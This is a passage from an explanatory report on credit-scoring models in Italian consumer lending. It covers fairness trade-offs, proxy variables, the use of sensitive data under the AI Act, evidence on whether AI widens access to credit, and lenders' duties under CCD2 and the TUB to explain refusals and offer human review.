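The model looks fair to the risk department because, in both groups, approved loans default at similar rates and a refusal is about equally likely to be a mistake. But it refuses creditworthy applicants in group B almost twice as often as those in group A. It also approves 72% of applicants in group A and 54% in group B, which breaches statistical parity, the requirement that approval rates be equal.

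The conflict is arithmetic. Let *r* be the share of a group that would repay, *a* the share the model approves, and *q* the share of refused applicants who would have repaid. Then

share of good borrowers refused = (1 − *a*) × *q* / *r*

Here *q* is about 41% in both groups. But fewer people in group B would repay, so the model refuses more of them, and the good borrowers it refuses make up a larger share of all good borrowers in the group. If approvals and refusals are equally reliable in both groups, the share of good borrowers refused must differ, unless the groups repay at the same rate or the model never refuses a good borrower.

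The lender could relax the cut-off for group B. Suppose it approved 125 more applicants, of whom 88 repaid. It would then refuse 14.4% of good borrowers in that group, almost the same as in group A, but 9.9% of its loans to group B would default. Using different cut-offs for different groups may also be unlawful direct discrimination if group membership is a protected characteristic. It is usually safer to look for better data on group B, so that the model makes fewer mistakes about its members.

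Real lenders know the approval rates and, eventually, the defaults on approved loans. They never see the 116 and the 189, because they did not lend to those people. They can estimate the missing outcomes by assuming that refused applicants resemble approved ones with similar scores. This assumption is weakest for the people the model may have misjudged. Credit bureau records help where an applicant borrowed elsewhere, though the other lender's approval suggests it knew something favourable about the applicant.

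Lending to a random sample of refused applicants would give direct evidence. In group B, however, most of those loans would default, and a sample of 50 would still leave a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. CCD2 also allows a consumer loan only where the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay, which limits such experiments to applicants just below the cut-off. A lender can more easily compare the two groups' default rates just above the cut-off. If group B's borderline loans default less often than group A's, the model probably sets a stricter standard for group B.

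Bonaccorsi di Patti and colleagues explain that the gap can get worse if it isn't corrected, because a lender that rejects more applicants from group B has even less data on that group when it refits the model.

The AI Act sets no numerical fairness target for lenders. Article 10 requires the provider to examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to act on them, but it sets no maximum gap and does not specify which measure to use. Article 9 leaves the test thresholds to the provider. In 2022 the Bank's researchers found only a few general references to non-discrimination in Italian rules on the treatment of bank customers. CCD2 goes further by prohibiting discrimination in the conditions for obtaining consumer credit on grounds that include sex, ethnic origin and disability. It permits different conditions if objective criteria justify them, but this must be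 argued case by case, and CCD2 sets no percentage either.

Some testing software flags any group whose approval rate is less than four-fifths of another's. It would flag Group B, at 75%. The four-fifths threshold comes from American employment guidelines and is not a rule of EU credit law, but a lender can use it to decide when to investigate. The lender should choose its measures and limits before it sees the results, and record its reasons.

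### Proxies and sensitive data

Deleting a sensitive attribute does little if other variables, known as proxies, reveal it. The classic case is redlining, in which a lender's use of postcodes disadvantages an ethnic group concentrated in one neighbourhood. Bonaccorsi di Patti and colleagues also mention a minimum number of years in work, which tends to exclude younger applicants. Both variables may help to predict default, so the lender has to ask how much they improve the prediction and which applicants they disadvantage.

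One test is to train a separate model to predict the sensitive attribute from the scoring model's inputs. If this second model can tell men from women with high accuracy, removing sex from the data has achieved little. The lender can then remove the suspected proxies one by one and measure how the scoring model's accuracy and the gap between groups change. It should drop any variable that widens the gap but adds almost nothing to accuracy. A variable that measures ability to repay, such as disposable income, may be justified even if it differs between groups.

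These tests need the attributes that the lender removed. Sex and age are not among the special categories of data that EU law protects most strictly, and Italian lenders normally hold both already, because every applicant supplies a tax code that encodes sex and date of birth. A lender with a lawful basis for the processing can therefore compare men with women, and younger with older applicants, without collecting more data. In 2022, only one of the ten lenders ran such checks regularly. The others probably didn't because of their priorities more than because they lacked the data.

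Ethnic origin, health and religion are special categories of personal data. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act added Article 4a, which exceptionally lets the provider of a high-risk system use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, says that, among other conditions, synthetic or anonymised data must be inadequate for the task, technical limits must restrict re-use, security must be state of the art and the provider must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. DLA Piper notes that the provider must meet all the safeguards.

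A bank that only deploys a vendor's score may also be able to run such tests, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, a summary written before final adoption. That matters because the vendor may have tested its score on a population unlike the bank's applicants. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI* by the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, but the bias checks become compulsory only in December 2027.

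Article 4a permits the use of sensitive data for testing, but a lender cannot rely on it to include ethnicity in the score. Few lenders know their applicants' ethnic origin, however, and the applicants who volunteer it may not be typical. Country of birth is a rough substitute that misses the Italian-born children of immigrants.

### Whether AI widens access to credit

Signorini also described a potential benefit in his July 2025 speech, saying that, on the Bank of Italy's evidence, AI can make it easier for firms to borrow when they have a short credit record or when information about them is scattered. His footnote cites a study of banks that use AI and big data by Branzoli, Rainone, Supino and Fuster, which was forthcoming at the time and is apparently still unpublished. *The role of banks' technology adoption in credit markets during the pandemic* (Branzoli, Rainone and Supino, 2023),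 an earlier paper by three of them, found that Italian banks with more information technology increased their lending to firms more than other banks did after the Covid-19 outbreak. That paper is about technology in general, so it cannot replace the unpublished study as evidence about AI.

Signorini also said that banks making extensive use of these technologies support the most dynamic businesses more actively. *Innovative banks and innovative firms* (Del Prete, Schiaffi and Soggia) summarises the study behind this remark. The study combined a survey of 263 banks with credit register data for 2010 to 2019 and compared how different banks treated the same young, innovative firm in the same year. Banks that had invested in financial technology to assess and monitor borrowers lent such firms 8–10% more, at interest rates 0.2–0.3 percentage points lower. Their loans to these firms were also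 almost 2 percentage points less likely to go bad.

Comparing how different banks treated the same firm is a strong design because it rules out the possibility that banks with more technology simply had better customers. The extra lending also appeared only where banks used the technology to evaluate borrowers. But the technology included data systems and other digital tools as well as AI, and the data end before the pandemic.

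*Artificial intelligence and relationship lending* (Gambacorta, Sabatini and Schiaffi, 2025) examined AI scoring in Italian banks' lending to firms in the year before and the year after Covid-19 struck. In normal times, AI limited a bank's ability to overcharge long-standing customers it knew more about than its rivals did. During the crisis, firms that borrowed from banks that used AI got less protection from their long relationships. Few of the banks in the sample used AI, so the result needs confirmation, but it suggests that a model's benefits in good years may not last into a recession.

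All this research concerns firms, while Annex III protects natural persons. The innovative firms in the study by Del Prete and colleagues came from a register open only to companies, so none of those borrowers was a natural person. The mechanism could partly carry over to consumers, since current-account data may show that a young worker with no loan history pays the rent on time. But part of the gain for firms came from continuous monitoring, and interest rates fell most on unsecured credit lines. A single car loan to a consumer offers less scope for such gains.

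There is less evidence on individuals. Two of the ten lenders in 2022 had built models for groups that credit data usually cover poorly, but the paper gives no repayment results for them. It also reviews research by Bartlett, Morse, Stanton and Wallace on American mortgages, which found that Latino and African-American borrowers paid about 8 basis points more than comparable customers. The gap was roughly a third smaller at financial technology firms, where refusal rates did not differ between the two groups.

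Lending decisions made by people can be unfair too. Bonaccorsi di Patti and colleagues cite Albareto and Mistrulli, who found that between 2004 and 2008 Italian banks charged immigrant-owned micro-businesses about 0.7 percentage points more than comparable Italian-owned ones. The gap narrowed as the owners built up a credit history, which gives some reason to hope that better information helps. An Italian lender that wants to claim its model helps consumers in the same way can compare approvals and defaults among applicants with short credit histories before and after it introduced the model.

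## Informing the borrower and handling a request for human review

Suppose the applicant rejected by the scorecard, with an estimated 15.4% probability of default, had applied for a €9,000 personal loan through a bank's app. She will want to know why she was refused and whether a person will review her application. Legislative Decree 212/2025 rewrote Article 124-bis of the TUB to transpose Article 18 of CCD2, and the new text sets out the lender's obligations to her from the moment she applies.

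### When the rules start to bind lenders

CCD2 has applied since 20 November 2026, but Italian lenders have longer to comply. Article 6 of the decree, as published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale, requires them to comply by that date or, if later, within 90 days of the Bank of Italy's implementing provisions taking effect. The Bank has not issued those provisions. On 21 November, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Credito consumo* reported that the Bank had not yet put a draft out for consultation and was aiming to finish by spring. Lenders are therefore unlikely to face an enforceable duty under the new Article 124-bis before the summer of 2027.

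The economy minister signed the *Decreto 9 luglio 2026* (2026) as chair of the CICR, the interministerial committee for credit and savings. The decree requires the Bank to specify which factors are relevant when lenders check whether a consumer can repay, and how and under what conditions they must carry out the check. The Bank's specifications must be consistent with EU law and prudential rules. The decree doesn't mention explanations or human review, but the Bank could still cover them because Article 124-bis gives it a general power to implement the rules on creditworthiness. The old implementing rules remain in force until the lenders' deadline passes.

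Giovanni De Cristofaro, president of the consumer association Adiconsum, told Radiocor that creditworthiness checks are among the parts of the reform that must wait for the Bank's provisions. He added that the directive is very detailed and leaves no room for discretion, which is a good reason for lenders to start now. The decree already sets out in full the rights to an explanation and a review, and the Bank's provisions can hardly remove them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has also given applicants some of these rights since 2018.

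### Which assessments the rules cover

The new rights under Article 124-bis apply when an assessment relies "even only in part" (*anche solo in parte*) on automated processing of the consumer's personal data. Article 22 of the GDPR is narrower, covering only decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. If a loan officer looks at the score and the payslips and then refuses the loan, the bank can argue that Article 22 does not apply, but it cannot make that argument about Article 124-bis. The new rights also apply whether or not the score counts as AI. A simple logistic scorecard that falls outside the AI Act is still automated processing, and so is a program that divides instalments by income. The rights will therefore cover nearly all Italian consumer loans.

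Whether Italy has gone further than the directive is debatable. Article 18 of CCD2 grants the rights where the assessment "involves the use of automated processing". CCD2 mostly sets uniform rules, which national law may neither weaken nor strengthen, so a lender could argue that Italy had no power to widen these rights. It would add that the phrase "human intervention" comes from Article 22 of the GDPR, where it makes sense because no person has yet been involved. On this view, an applicant has already had human intervention if a loan officer has studied her file.

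The directive's text fits better with a rule that also covers partly automated assessments. An assessment that relies partly on a score involves automated processing, and the EU legislators left out the word "solely", which they knew from Article 22 of the GDPR. A rule limited to fully automated decisions would also have added little to the GDPR. The Italian wording probably just spells out what the directive means, and a lender would be unwise to count on a court interpreting it narrowly.

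In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A lender had refused an applicant because of a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that its clients made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court wanted to close a gap in protection, since otherwise the agency would not have to explain the score and the lender would be unable to.

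An Italian bank that buys scores from an agency should therefore assume that the agency may have its own duties under Article 22. The ruling applies less directly to a score the bank calculates itself, because the bank already holds the information. But if its loan officers override only one score in a hundred, an applicant can fairly argue that the decision was effectively based on the score alone, with the officer's approval a formality.

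Mortgage borrowers have most of the same rights, but under a separate article. The decree deleted the reference to automated processing from the TUB's article on mortgage assessments and added Article 127-ter, which extends the rules on notice, explanation and review to any financing contract. The new article refers to the "customer" instead of the "consumer", and on its wording it covers a mortgage, a personal loan above the €100,000 limit for consumer credit, and a business loan to a sole trader. It does not protect companies, because they have no personal data.

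Article 127-ter also helps lenders. The GDPR prohibits solely automated decisions this significant unless they are necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards. The article relies on the last exception, so a bank that wants to decide small loans without a loan officer can now cite Italian law instead of collecting consent. In *SCHUFA*, the Court required such national laws to respect the GDPR's general principles as well, and no court appears to have reviewed the Italian clause.

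### Before the assessment begins

The lender must tell the applicant about her rights before the automated processing starts. In an app, the notice has to appear before she submits the form and the lender queries a credit database. Putting the notice in the contract is too late, because an applicant who is refused never sees a contract. The lender must also tell her beforehand if an outside firm will do the processing.

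Informing borrowers in time is harder with pre-approved loans, because a bank that scores its current-account holders overnight and offers some of them credit in the morning has started processing their data before anyone applied. If the bank intends to rely on that score for the loan, it should inform customers before scoring them. Article 124 of the TUB separately requires lenders to disclose that a personalised offer is based on automated processing.

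Article 124-bis also limits the lender to information on the applicant's economic and financial situation that is necessary and proportionate to the loan's nature, length, value and risks. The lender must verify this information appropriately. Two years of bank transactions might be proportionate for a €60,000 loan but are hard to justify for a loan to buy a €300 phone. Article 124-bis excludes social networks as a source, and Article 125 also bans processing their data to assess creditworthiness, with no exception for applicants who consent.

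The same ban covers the GDPR's special categories, such as health, religion, political opinions and trade union membership. Transaction data often contain such information, since a payment to a clinic, a parish or a union can reveal it, and the Court of Justice has held that data revealing it indirectly also count. A lender that feeds transactions into a model should first remove those payments or merge them into a general spending total. The ban applies to processing data to assess creditworthiness. Testing a model for bias is arguably a different purpose, but the decree does not address this.

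For mortgages, Article 120-undecies of the TUB already requires lenders to base the assessment on necessary, proportionate and appropriately verified information about the consumer's finances. But Article 127-ter does not extend the explicit bans on using social network data and special categories of personal data to mortgages, so applicants must rely on the GDPR's general rules on those two points.

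### What an explanation must contain

If a borrower asks, the lender must give a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing and how the processing affected the decision. Borrowers can ask for one even if they were not refused credit, for example if they applied for €9,000 and were offered €5,000.

The best guide to what the explanation should contain is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice decided in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked for the "meaningful information about the logic involved" required by Article 15 of the GDPR. The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied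 to the customer's data to reach the result. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The Court suggested that it might be enough to show how far different data would have changed the result.

To explain the refusal to the applicant, the lender would rerun the scorecard without her late payment, which would show that this one entry made the difference. A list of Shapley values might satisfy a validator, but she could not learn this from it.

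A company can't refuse all explanation just because trade secrets are involved. The Court held that a company relying on trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. It rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk. The ruling interprets the GDPR, but Article 124-bis uses similar language about the logic of the processing, and courts will probably read the two together. Article 124-bis also requires a lender that uses an outside firm's processing to take the necessary steps to obtain all the information required for the explanation, so a bank that bought a score without securing that information in the contract can't use the vendor's secrecy as an excuse.

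The AI Act has its own right to an explanation in Article 86, which will matter once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

| | TUB, Articles 124-bis and 127-ter | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Assessments that rely even partly on automated processing | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Decisions based on a high-risk system's output, with similar effects, that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights |
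| Who must answer | The lender | Whoever controls the processing, possibly a credit agency | The deployer, usually the lender |
| Content | The assessment, the logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Human review | Yes | Yes, or equivalent safeguards in national law | No |

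Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. CCD2 provides that right for consumer credit, so Article 86 will add little there. Mortgage applicants and sole traders may find Article 86 more useful, since their right to an explanation under Article 127-ter comes from Italian law.

### Writing the refusal notice

A lender that refuses an application must tell the consumer without delay. Where relevant, it must also tell her that the decision is based on automated processing, inform her of the rights described above, and explain how to ask for a review. If the refusal is based on information in a credit database, Article 125 requires the lender to name the database and give her, immediately and free of charge, the search result and the entries that led to the refusal. For mortgages, the lender need only give the database's name and the search result.

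The lender must also direct the applicant to debt advice where appropriate. That may be difficult in Italy, where, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, debt advice is a niche service provided by a few accredited anti-usury foundations.

A notice can include every required item and still fail to inform the borrower. In a memorandum of 18 May 2026 to Parliament's committee on simplification, the Bank of Italy (2026) concluded that disclosure had been only partly effective in protecting customers. Firms still paid more attention to their own legal risk than to whether customers understood, so they produced more and more documents. The Bank wants duties of fair conduct alongside disclosure. The memorandum does not discuss credit scoring, but one of its examples applies well there too. Customers disputing unauthorised payments often couldn't find out whom to contact or what to send, and in 2024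 the Bank asked firms to replace generic references to the law with clear instructions. The Bank's transparency rules also call for short sentences, each with one main piece of information.

Deputy governor Trequattrini (2026) gave a speech in Bari on 1 December titled *Competenze, pensiero critico e tutela della privacy nella finanza digitale* ("Skills, critical thinking and privacy protection in digital finance"). According to Teleborsa's *Bankitalia, Trequattrini* (2026), he argued that regulation alone cannot close the gap between fast-moving digital markets and people's skills, which grow more slowly. His example was savers who buy thematic funds without understanding the costs. A borrower reading about a credit score is in much the same position, so the notice has to make sense to someone who has never heard of credit scores.

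The law requires the explanation only on request, but a lender that puts it in the refusal notice will save many applicants a letter. For the applicant in the scorecard example, the notice could read:

> We have refused your application for a €9,000 loan. Our decision relies on an automated credit score, which put the risk that you would not repay at 15.4%, above our limit of 10%. Two things raised your risk most. Your loan instalments are high compared with your income, and the [name] credit database shows one late payment, to [lender] in [month]. Your estimated risk would have been within our limit without the late payment (9.1%) or with instalments in our normal range (6.9%). If the late payment is a mistake, or if your situation has changed, you can tell us. You can also ask for a fuller explanation, give us your views and have an employee review the assessment and our decision. This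 is free. You can write to [address] or call [number], and we will reply within 30 days. If you are struggling with debts, [organisation] offers advice at [number].

Compare a notice of a more familiar kind:

> We carefully evaluated your request, partly by automated means, and regret that it does not currently meet our credit policies. The outcome reflects multiple factors processed by a proprietary algorithm. Your rights are set out in Article 124-bis TUB and in the privacy policy on our website.

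The second notice does disclose the automated processing, but it does not describe her rights, explain how to ask for a review, or mention the database entry. She would therefore never learn that one late payment decided the outcome. If that entry is an error, her next loan application will probably be refused as well.

The figures in the first notice have to come from the model that made the decision. A lender using the tree model from the earlier example would have to drop the sentence about the late payment.

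### Carrying out the review

Suppose the applicant replies that she paid on time and that her car loan ends next month. The reviewer should first check the disputed payment with the lender that reported it. If the lender reported it as late by mistake, the reviewer corrects the input and reruns the scorecard, and the application passes. If the payment was late, the end of the car loan may still be enough for the application to pass, because the instalments contributed more to the refusal than the late payment did. The reviewer would ask for the loan statement and rerun the scorecard with the lower instalments.

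Her views may also include facts that the scorecard doesn't cover, such as a late payment during a hospital stay. The ban on using health data to assess creditworthiness applies even if she volunteers the information and it helps her application. It is safer to ask whether the late payment was an isolated event and check her record since then, without recording the diagnosis.

Article 124-bis describes the review as part of a right to human intervention, so the reviewer has to consider what the applicant wrote and be able to change the result. Rerunning the same model on the same data only repeats the automated assessment. The decree does not require the reviewer to be someone other than the employee who handled the original application, but a lender would be sensible to choose someone else. It also sets no deadline, but one month is a reasonable target because the GDPR normally allows that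 long for answering a request for access to personal data.

The right to a review does not entitle the applicant to a loan, and the reviewer cannot waive the rule that borrowers must be likely to repay. If the lender still refuses, it should give its reasons again, including how it assessed the applicant's arguments, and keep them on file.

### Where the applicant can complain

The applicant first complains in writing to the lender, which normally has 60 days to answer under the Bank of Italy's transparency rules. If the reply is unsatisfactory or the lender does not reply, she can apply to the Banking and Financial Ombudsman (*Arbitro Bancario Finanziario*, ABF), an out-of-court body that the Bank supports. An application costs €20, which the lender refunds if she wins, and she does not need a lawyer. The ABF can find that a lender failed to explain its decision or review it properly, but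 it is unlikely to replace the lender's judgement about whether to lend. Its decisions are not binding, but it publishes the names of firms that ignore them.

The borrower can also report the lender to the Bank of Italy. The Bank does not settle individual disputes, but it uses such reports in its supervision. Under the decree, breaches of the new Article 127-ter can lead to an administrative fine, as can breaches of Article 124-bis. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, the Bank, as market surveillance authority, will also receive complaints about scoring systems.

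The data protection authority (*Garante per la protezione dei dati personali*) is the better choice when the dispute is about data, such as when a credit agency won't explain its score or a lender has used social network profiles. It can examine material that the company calls a trade secret, order disclosure and impose fines, but it cannot award compensation. For compensation, the borrower has to go to the civil courts and prove a loss, such as the extra interest she paid on a more expensive loan elsewhere. Under Italian law she can't take the same data protection claim against the same party to both the authority and the courts, so she should decide which remedy she wants before filing.

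If the late payment was recorded by mistake, she may not need to go to any of these bodies. Article 125 requires lenders to promptly correct any wrong information they have reported to a database, and she can apply again once the entry is gone.
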